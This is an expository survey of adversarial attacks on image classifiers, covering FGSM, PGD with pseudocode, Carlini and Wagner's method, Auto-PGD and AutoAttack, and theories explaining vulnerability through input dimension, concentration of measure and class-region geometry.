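A single step does much worse when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner gave FGSM a random target class for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and searched for the smallest ε that worked. FGSM reached the target for 2% of the images, however large a step they allowed. The gradient at x describes how the loss changes near x, so it may be a poor guide for a step long enough to reach a distant class.

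### Repeating the step

An attacker can reduce the loss by repeatedly computing its gradient with respect to the input and taking a short step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used steps of one brightness level out of 255. After each step, they clipped every pixel to within ε of its original value. For ε up to 16 levels, they took 1.25ε steps, so an ε of 8 levels took 10 steps. This was enough to reach the limit and make a few corrections.

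"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared FGSM with the repeated step on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 even at the smallest budgets. Raising the budget to 32 levels made little further difference, as we would expect if the gradient at the original image predicts the loss poorly more than a few levels away. The repeated step reduced accuracy more than FGSM did at every budget below 48 levels.

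Kurakin and colleagues also ran a targeted version, in which the target for each image was the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They chose this target because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. The network misclassified most images even when the allowed change was fairly small. In Carlini and Wagner's later test, repeated sign steps reached a random target for 99% of ImageNet images and the least likely class for 98%.

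Repeating a step and then clipping is a form of PGD, in which the projection returns a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack for a fixed budget. They began each run at a random point in the allowed set instead of at x, so that an attacker could repeat the search and keep the best result. A targeted L∞ version looks like this, where clip(v, a, b) raises any entry below a to a and lowers any entry above b to b:

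```
PGD(x, t, ε, α, N, R)
    best ← x
    repeat R times:                          # random starts
        δ ← random values between −ε and ε
        x′ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
        repeat N times:                      # gradient steps
            g ← gradient of loss(x′, t) with respect to x′
            x′ ← x′ − α · sign(g)
            x′ ← clip(x′, x − ε, x + ε)      # back within the budget
            x′ ← clip(x′, 0, 1)              # back to a valid image
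        if loss(x′, t) < loss(best, t):
            best ← x′
    return best
```

This becomes FGSM when N and R are 1, α equals ε and δ starts at zero. An L2 attack replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, as in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026). It also shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

Suppose PGD starts at x in the four-input example, with ε = 0.35 and α = 0.1. The first three steps reduce cat's lead over ship from 4 to 2.8, 1.6 and then 0.4. The fourth step would move every input 0.4 away from its original value, so PGD clips the distance to 0.35, where ship leads by 0.2.

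Mądry and colleagues measured the effect of extra steps and starts. They ran untargeted attacks, using the cross-entropy loss, on an MNIST network they had trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

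FGSM succeeded on about 3 images in 100, and the most thorough PGD attack on more than 9. Longer runs may do better partly because they let each pixel move further. The 40-step attack used a step size of 0.01, so a pixel could move by at most 0.4 in total. That is too little for a pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value to reach the other end of its range, which is 0.6 away.

### Carlini and Wagner's algorithm

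Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem of finding the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network give a chosen output. Their L2 attack minimises the squared length of δ plus a constant c times the margin loss.

A change of variables keeps the pixels valid. The attack changes a number w and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Since tanh(w) lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping pixels to this range after every step would interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because it changes the values the optimiser has just set. Clipping inside the loss would create flat spots. Once a pixel's unclipped value is far above 1, a small reduction has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and cannot bring it back.

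In their comparison of methods, clipping after each step gave a slightly smaller average distortion than tanh (3.41 against 3.47) with the margin loss and a random target on MNIST. The tanh change of variables also makes dark and bright pixels move more slowly than mid-grey ones. A pixel of value p moves at a rate of 2p(1 − p) per unit of w, which is 0.5 for mid-grey but about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01.

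The second part is the optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and gives each variable its own step size. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

The last part is a binary search for c, which lowers c after a successful attack and raises it after a failed one. The four-input example shows why the smallest successful c is a good choice. With c = 0.1 and κ = 0, the best perturbation has length 0.346 and leaves a gap of 1.6. With c = 1/6, it has length 0.577 and closes the gap exactly. A larger c gives the same perturbation, because the loss stops falling at zero.

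In a neural network, a larger c does tend to make the perturbation larger. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger. The smallest c that succeeded gave a perturbation within 5% of the smallest found for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

The L∞ norm needed a different approach because it depends only on the largest entry of δ. A penalty on the norm reduces that entry but not another that is almost as large. The second entry then becomes the largest, and the search alternates between reducing the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry by the amount it exceeded a threshold τ, and lowered τ by a tenth whenever all the entries were below it. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least to the result, until the attack failed.

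On ImageNet with random targets, their L∞ attack succeeded every time with an average distortion of 0.006, compared with 0.01 for repeated sign steps. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, repeated sign steps needed a distortion of only 0.0078, while their attack needed 0.0092, so their claim to have beaten earlier attacks in every case is slightly too strong. Their L∞ attack was also about ten times slower, though none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

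### Why descent usually succeeds

If the loss has many local minima, gradient descent can get stuck in a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They maximised the cross-entropy of the correct class and continued each run until the cross-entropy stopped rising.

The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. On the straight line between two end points, the cross-entropy dipped in the middle, so the end points were on separate peaks rather than one plateau. But for each image, the final cross-entropy values fell in a narrow range with no outliers, both for an ordinary network and for one trained to resist attacks.

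An attacker therefore doesn't need to find the highest peak. The label changes as soon as a wrong class scores higher than the correct one. On an ordinary network, most peaks around an image are usually high enough for that, so almost any starting point works. FGSM alone reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

From this experiment they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better peaks than PGD, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist where PGD could not find them. On networks trained for robustness, small differences in peak height decide whether the attack succeeds on some images. In the table above, twenty starts caused nearly 3 more misclassifications in every 100 images than one start did. Croce and Hein later attacked a robust MNIST network from the same group. An improved PGD with cross-entropy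 left its accuracy at 90.57%, while a random search without gradients reduced it to 88.56%. The narrow range of peak heights was good evidence that PGD gives consistent results, but it could not show that those results were the best available.

### Where the search goes wrong

A poor step size is the simplest cause of failure. In the four-input example, a budget of 0.35 is enough to reach "ship", but 20 steps of 0.01 move each input by only 0.2 and leave a gap of 1.6. Steps can also be too long. A sign step of 2ε moves every pixel to one end of its range, wherever it started, so the search can never settle in between.

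This mistake still appears in published work. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, followed up an earlier result in which PGD had been weaker than FGSM on two data sets because its step size was 0.01. Ten steps of that size can use at most a third of a budget of 0.3, whereas FGSM uses the whole budget in one step. PGD grew steadily stronger as the step size increased, and it beat FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

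Flat regions of the loss also stop a search. On distilled networks, whose cross-entropy gradients round to zero, L-BFGS failed until Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits. For FGSM, they divided the logits by a constant to restore the gradient. The attack still failed for reasons they could not explain, so a usable gradient at the starting point is evidently not enough for a single step to succeed.

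Rounding can also undo a successful attack. The search treats pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. A large perturbation survives rounding, and Carlini and Wagner say that rounding rarely matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1. Their own perturbations were much smaller, with an average L2 length of 0.96 on ImageNet with random targets. Spread evenly over 268,203 values, that would be 0.47 of a brightness level per value, and rounding to the nearest level would erase all of it. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of the change remains. Where rounding did restore the old label, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the target label returned, and this repair never failed. Kurakin and colleagues avoided the problem by changing pixel values in whole brightness levels.

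### Automatic step sizes and later changes

In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) addressed the problem of a badly chosen step size by drawing the step size at random. They reported better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts the step size according to progress. They had noticed that ordinary PGD stops improving after a few steps unless the steps are extremely short, and that extremely short steps don't lead to better results in the end. Running it for longer therefore adds little. Auto-PGD asks the user only for the number of steps:

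1. Begin with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed set. Each update combines the new step with the direction of the previous move, at weights of 0.75 and 0.25.
2. Review progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
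4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

Auto-PGD explores the allowed set early in the run, then refines the best candidate. When given more steps, it explores for longer, so its loss improves more slowly at first but ends at a better value.

Auto-PGD is only modestly better than PGD with a sensible fixed step size. Croce and Hein tried six versions of PGD on 43 models, using three step sizes with and without momentum. The version that most often did best used momentum and steps of ε/4. Compared with that version, Auto-PGD lowered average robust accuracy by a further 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with the DLR loss. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR had a larger effect than any of these reductions. The main benefit of Auto-PGD is that people don't have to choose the step size, which they can get wrong.

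AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two use Auto-PGD, with 100 steps per run. The third is FAB, from *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target as flat near the current point, moves towards it and repeats. The fourth attack is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries.

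Croce and Hein ran this combination without any tuning on 49 published models. For 48 of them, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of those the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For the remaining model, it gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than the original evaluation, which had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. An attack carefully set up by hand can therefore match AutoAttack, but it needs much more computation.

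Researchers in 2026 still use these methods with much the same settings. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tests its models with 20 PGD steps of ε/4 from three random starts, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) uses AutoAttack. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a new gradient attack for measuring robustness, repeats Croce and Hein's criticism of using a fixed step size.

Some recent work changes the direction of the step as well as its length. The sign of a number is the number divided by its absolute value, so a sign step is a gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, set by the current gradient alone. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) starts from this observation but sets the step sizes from accumulated gradients, and reports perturbations that are less visible and transfer better to other networks.

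Tondi and colleagues replace most of the descent with a direct calculation. Their attack, JMA, computes how every output changes with every input, treats those rates as constant and solves for the smallest L2 perturbation that would give the target label. For the four-input classifier, this gives the perturbation of length 0.577 in one step. A neural network is not linear, so JMA sometimes must recompute the rates at the new point and solve again. In their experiments on single-label classifiers, JMA performed about as well as the best existing attacks and took considerably less time.

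## Why a small change can reach any class: the argument from dimension

In the four-input example, every input had to move by a third of its range before the label changed from "cat" to "ship". A photograph has far more inputs, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the number of inputs is enough to explain why a tiny change to each one can change the label.

### Many tiny changes add up

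For a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, the change that closes the gap between two logits is

change per input = gap / (number of inputs × average weight difference)

The weight difference for an input is the absolute difference between the weights that the two classes give it. For cat and ship, the four differences average 3, so closing the gap of 4 takes a change of 4 / (4 × 3) = 1/3 per input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 inputs. Even if the weight differences average only 0.01, a change of 4 / 1,505 = 0.0027 per input closes a gap of 4. One brightness level is 1/255 = 0.0039, so this change is about two thirds of a level. An image file cannot store a fraction of a level, but moving every value by one full level shifts the gap by 5.9, more than the 4 needed.

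The attack works because every change has the sign that helps. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. Each input still shifts the gap by 0.000027 in one direction or the other, but 150,528 such shifts typically add up to only about 0.01. The coordinated change shifts the gap 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs. A network trained with random noise therefore learns little about the worst direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with random noise added to each pixel, and FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

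The argument applies whether the attacker wants a particular class or just any error, because each pair of classes has its own list of weight differences and the attacker only has to match the signs for the original class and the chosen one. But closing the gap between those two does not guarantee the chosen label, since a third class can end up with a higher logit than both. In the four-input example, the logit for "dog" equals the logit for "cat" at ε = 0.375, where both are 1, but the logit for "ship" has by then risen to 1.5. No valid input in this example gets the label "dog", because the fourth input would have to be larger than 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ and smaller than 2x₁ + x₂, which is impossible when no input is negative.

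More inputs make this kind of obstruction less likely. If the weights of different classes are unrelated, a step that closes the gap between the target's logit and the original class's raises the target's by about half the gap, lowers the original's by the other half and hardly changes the rest. A close runner-up then requires a larger step, but the target can still get the highest logit. The weights of real classes are somewhat related, so this argument gives a reason to expect success with most targets but does not prove it for all of them.

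### Whether neural networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that engineers design networks to behave nearly linearly because such networks are easier to train. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from these units is linear within each of many small regions of input space. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a single FGSM step of about one brightness level changed the label that GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier, gave to a photograph.

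*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region, as the strict version of this explanation requires, and found that they do not. The line between them crosses many regions, more than a line in a random direction does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

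These results rule out exact linearity, but the argument only requires the logits to keep changing at a fairly steady rate along the path, which they can do across many small bends. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rose almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial example, which supports this weaker version. The bends also help explain why repeated steps reach a chosen class far more often than a single step does.

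### The effect grows with the square root of the dimension

The formula above keeps the average weight difference at 0.01 however many inputs there are, so the effect of a fixed change per input grows in proportion to their number. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, object that weights normally get smaller as inputs become more numerous. Before training, engineers set the weights at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. This keeps the length of the weight vector fixed. A typical weight among d inputs is then proportional to 1/√d, and the combined effect of d changes of size ε is proportional to

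ε × d × 1/√d = ε√d

In the numerical example, the list of weight differences has a length of about 3.9. If the same length is spread over the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, the average difference is 0.14, and closing the gap of 4 requires changing each input by 0.037, or more than nine brightness levels. The photograph has 192 times as many inputs as the digit, but the change required per input is only 14 times smaller.

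Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for deep ReLU networks, both fully connected and convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The proof assumes random, untrained weights and describes the first-order change in the output for very small perturbations. Under these assumptions, the rule applies to the gradient of each logit, so it is also relevant when an attacker chooses the target class.

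They then checked whether the rule still holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy stayed the same, but the summed absolute gradient still grew with √d, and so did the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change. Strong enough robust training removed the dependence on image size.

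Copied pixels contain no new information. A network could average each block of copies, and fooling it would then take as large a change per pixel as on the small image. The growth in vulnerability must therefore come from how the networks learn, not from the larger input space alone.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had already found a case without such growth. They argued that when images get larger, the original score also adds up over more pixels, so the ratio between the score and the attacker's effect on it need not change. They trained linear classifiers to separate handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 and at 200 pixels a side, enlarging the digits by interpolation. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Changing the label of 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large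 ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

They also built a problem with 10,000 input dimensions and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its output was to shift the right half through grey to the opposite shade, which anyone can see.

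These counterexamples show that Goodfellow and colleagues' argument depends on the gap between logits staying modest while the weights on thousands of inputs add up to a large total. In the black-and-white problem, the gap grows with the number of pixels because every useful pixel separates the classes by its full range. Tanay and Griffin suggest that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because the boundary between two classes tilts along directions in which the training images vary little. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy but brings the boundary close to every image.

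### Proofs for networks with random weights

A series of theorems makes the linear argument rigorous for untrained networks. Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied fully connected ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and fewer units in each layer than in the one before. They showed that an input x with d values has an adversarial example at an L2 distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the L2 norm of x, and that following the gradient finds it. Bartlett and colleagues (2021) replaced the requirement that layers shrink with a much milder condition, which later work dropped.

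Most image classifiers were convolutional for years, so it mattered that the theory had not covered them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that convolutional networks with random weights also have adversarial examples, but it did not show how to find them, and its bound on their distance from the original input was larger than necessary. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved a smaller bound. It showed that, for any fixed input whose values are at most 1 in absolute value, a single gradient step flips the network's decision with probability at least 95% over the random choice of weights, and the length of that step does not grow with the dimension.

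Their assumptions are a fixed number of layers, limits on how the layers' widths may vary and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU itself but includes smooth versions of it. The network has one output, H, and its sign is the label. The proof is easiest to follow for an attack that takes many tiny gradient steps, and it rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

1. At the original input, H is at most a in absolute value, for some constant a.
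2. The gradient of H at that input has a length of at least C, for some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 along the whole path. Moving a distance of 2a/C against the gradient lowers H by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. Since H started no higher than a, it is now negative. The third fact is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues assumed and that Daniely and Mehalel prove here.

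For an image with 150,528 inputs of about 0.5 each, ‖x‖/√d is 0.5. A change of this length, spread evenly, is 0.0013 per input, about a third of a brightness level, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture. No attack could succeed with a much smaller change against every such network, because a random linear classifier already requires a change of this order.

The theorem covers a network with two classes, where causing any error also produces the attacker's chosen output. By the same reasoning, an attacker should be able to raise a target class's logit above that of the current class in a network with many classes, since the difference between two random outputs behaves like a single random output. This does not show that the target also beats every other class. The theorem also does not cover trained weights. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks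 via Isoperimetric Inequalities* cites proofs for trained networks, but only for two-layer ones.

### Proofs that hold for every classifier

Other theorems make hardly any assumptions about the classifier. They use concentration of measure, which means that in a high-dimensional space, almost every point is close to any set that fills half of the space.

All possible images with n inputs between 0 and 1 form an n-dimensional cube. Consider the half of the cube where the average brightness is above 0.5. A random image outside this half typically needs only slight brightening to enter it, because the average of n random values typically differs from 0.5 by 0.29/√n. Adding that amount to all n values gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.29, whatever n is. By contrast, two random images are typically √(n/6) apart, which is 158 for an image with 150,528 inputs.

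The same holds for a set of any shape that fills at least half of the cube. At most a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube lies further than ε from the set in L2. This bound is 4% for ε = 1 and less than 4 in a million for ε = 2. A perturbation of length 2, spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, changes each by 1.3 brightness levels.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a theorem about classifiers from this. Suppose the inputs of a class are spread over the cube with a probability density that never exceeds U, and the classifier gives that class's label to less than half of the cube. Then a random input from the class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

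1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The other labels together fill more than half of the cube, so nearly every point with the class's label is close to the edge of its region. The theorem shows only that the attacker can cause some error by moving the input out of that region, not which label the input will then get. Shafahi and colleagues obtained weaker guarantees for L∞ perturbations on the cube. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) also focused on arbitrary errors, using data on concentric spheres. They found that most points are close to an error even when the model is very accurate.

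*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to a class the attacker chooses. If the target class's region fills only a fraction V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra distance of √(ln(1/V)/π) before the neighbourhood of the region fills half of the cube. After that, the earlier argument applies. The extra distance is 1.5 for a thousand classes of equal volume and 0.86 for ten. It does not depend on the number of inputs, n, whereas the L2 length of a fixed change per pixel grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes negligible by comparison as images grow.

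The additional length of 1.5 still matters at ordinary input sizes. With 150,528 inputs and a typical change of 2.5 brightness levels, the perturbation has a length of about 3.8, so adding 1.5 makes it about 39% longer.

The assumption about volume is also open to doubt. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it reasonable that an accurate classifier gives each class a fair share of the cube. But photographs make up a vanishingly small part of the cube, and almost all the rest is noise, which a classifier can divide among the classes in any way and still be accurate on photographs.

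A more serious problem for both versions of the theorem is that the density bound U has to stay moderate, and for real images it is enormous. Suppose the images of a class spread over half the available range in each of 150,528 directions. They would fill 2^(−150,528) of the cube, so U would be at least 2^150,528. The theorem would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 182, which is greater than the typical distance between two random images.

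Measurements suggest that real classes take up even less room. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the geometric mean width across directions, calculated from the average box volume, was 0.45 at 32 pixels a side and 0.05 at 96 pixels. The exact widths are uncertain because the estimate required enlarging each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, crops and similar edits. With perturbations of realistic size, the guaranteed probability of an adversarial example was below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images.

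This does not show that robust classifiers exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that robustness is possible only if at least one class is confined to a tiny volume in this way. The proof also gives a condition that guarantees a robust classifier exists. That condition also requires the classes to be well separated, and nobody has a practical way to check whether real images meet it.

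### The regions that networks assign to each class

The concentration theorems describe the data and the space around them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) instead examines the regions that particular networks assign to each class. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images, natural or not, that the network assigns to c with probability above 0.9.

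They sampled this set with a targeted attack that did not limit the size of the perturbation. Each run started from random noise, took gradient steps that raised the log-probability of class c, clipped the pixels to the valid range, and stopped when the probability passed 0.9. For CIFAR-10, they collected up to a million samples per class.

They mainly used the participation ratio to measure the dimension of the set. This is the square of the sum of the samples' variances along their main directions, divided by the sum of the squares of those variances. The ratio is 3,072 if the samples vary equally in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image, and 1 if they vary in only one direction.

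| Network | Inputs | Participation ratio of a class region | Participation ratio of natural images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. It gave a dimension of about 20 for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the standard network's regions. The second figure is only a lower bound, because the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

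CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues searched for images with a match score of at least 0.6 for a given caption. This is about twice the score of a typical photograph with a simple correct caption. The region of images that reached this threshold had the same dimension for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the images found for both captions looked like noise.

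They conclude that networks confidently assign exponentially many images to a class that no person would choose for them. They propose that this explains adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region extends through nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must be close to it. Unlike Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, this explanation applies to a chosen class.

#### The ellipsoid model

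To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replaced a class region with a randomly placed d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (the larger of 0 and √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The formula follows from the fact that the difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat, the attacker has to cover the whole difference between the image and the ellipsoid's centre. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid already extends a distance of R towards the image, and the attacker covers only what is left.

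With D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, it is about 50 in the paper's simulation. The formula gives only about 11 for the full-dimensional case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its short axes, along which the image sticks out furthest.

The model reproduces the trend in real perturbations but not their size. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8 brightness levels, which allows a squared L2 distance of at most 3. In the model, an attack with this budget would fall far short of even the full-dimensional ellipsoid, yet the standard network in the table has a robust accuracy of zero under the same budget.

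#### Two predictions and what they establish

If excess dimension causes the vulnerability, more robust networks should have class regions of lower dimension, and those regions should be further from any given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy varied widely, and both held. The average squared distance from random noise to a class region was about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. For "truck", the one class they report, distances from natural images were slightly shorter than distances from noise and closely correlated with them. ImageNet networks showed the same two trends.

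Samples also began to resemble their class when the dimension was low. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some samples from them were recognisable as animals. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, and its samples still looked like noise.

The evidence is a correlation among networks that differ in many other ways, mostly in their robustness training. The study did not test whether directly lowering the dimension of a network's regions makes the network more robust.

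The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Every run starts from noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network reaches 0.9 confidence after a tiny change, the final samples are still nearly the original noise, so their participation ratio must be close to 3,072. The ratio can be low only if the samples have to move far. Short distances could therefore produce a high measured dimension, rather than the other way around.

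In the strict mathematical sense, the class regions of all these networks, including the robust ones, have the full 3,072 dimensions. This is because a network's probabilities vary continuously, so any image above the 0.9 threshold can change slightly in every direction and stay above it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out, but this does not by itself determine a region's volume or how far the region is from a photograph.

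The sampling produced direct evidence that a network's classes can be reached from noise. The search completed for all but two of the 180 combinations of 18 networks and ten classes, and both failures involved robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues had left out networks that hide their gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation, and this selection favoured success.

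### What happens as images get larger

The theorems do not settle what happens with real images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured it. They took three collections of high-resolution images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so that the content stayed the same while the number of input values per image rose from 12,288 to 480,000. One collection shows seeds of 15 vegetables, another 30 dishes, and the third contains synthetic images that the classifier must attribute to one of ten image generators.

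They trained 192 networks, combining four architectures with ordinary training and three defences. They ran an L2 attack on each network, taking small steps and stopping as soon as the attack succeeded, and recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change to the inputs) needed to succeed on 90% of the images. The table shows this error as a typical change in brightness levels for the network that was hardest to attack at each size. The last column gives the ratio of the mean squared error needed to produce a chosen class to that needed to produce any wrong class, averaged over targets.

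| Images | Any error, 64 → 400 pixels | Chosen class, 64 → 400 pixels | Ratio at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 levels | 12.9 → 2.5 levels | 3.82, 3.32, 2.17, 2.25 |
| Dishes | 4.5 → 1.9 levels | 8.5 → 3.1 levels | 3.56, 3.17, 2.92, 2.63 |
| Image generators | 2.2 → 0.5 levels | 4.0 → 0.9 levels | 3.46, 2.27, 2.52, 3.90 |

Both kinds of attack became easier on all three collections. For the seeds, the perturbation needed to produce a chosen class was about twice as long as the one needed to cause any error when images had 64 pixels, and about 1.5 times as long when they had 400. The corresponding ratios of squared length were 3.8 and 2.3.

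The decline in the relative size of the perturbation is less certain than the decline in its absolute size. For the image generators, the ratio fell and then rose above its starting value. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise to the tiny size of the perturbations, which makes ratios sensitive to numerical error. The ratio may also have risen because the hardest network to attack had different architectures at different image sizes. This also affects the comparison for the seeds between 64 and 128 pixels. For the dishes, the same architecture and defence were the hardest to attack at every size, and the ratio fell steadily from 3.6 to 2.6.

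The results fit the square-root rule only loosely. When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels wide, the number of inputs grows 39-fold, so under the rule the change per input should shrink by a factor of 6.3. The change needed to reach a chosen class shrank by a factor of 5.1 for the seeds, 2.7 for the dishes and 4.4 for the image generators. Larger versions of these pictures also contain finer detail, which may give networks new patterns to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the geometry of the space, the structure of the images or the design of the networks.

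Averages can hide a class that is out of reach, so they also examined the hardest target for each network. For the seeds, reaching that target required a typical change of 16.5 brightness levels at 64 pixels and 3 levels at 400. They report trying every pair of original and target classes and finding none that made the attack practically impossible.

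## What the perturbation exploits, and why it carries over to other models

High dimension explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in a logit. It does not explain why a trained network responds so strongly to those particular changes, or why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another with different weights. Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people do not notice. Networks learn these patterns because they improve accuracy, and an adversarial perturbation adds the patterns of another class. On their account, the same perturbation often fools other networks because they have learned similar patterns.

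### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is clearly above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x + δ) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

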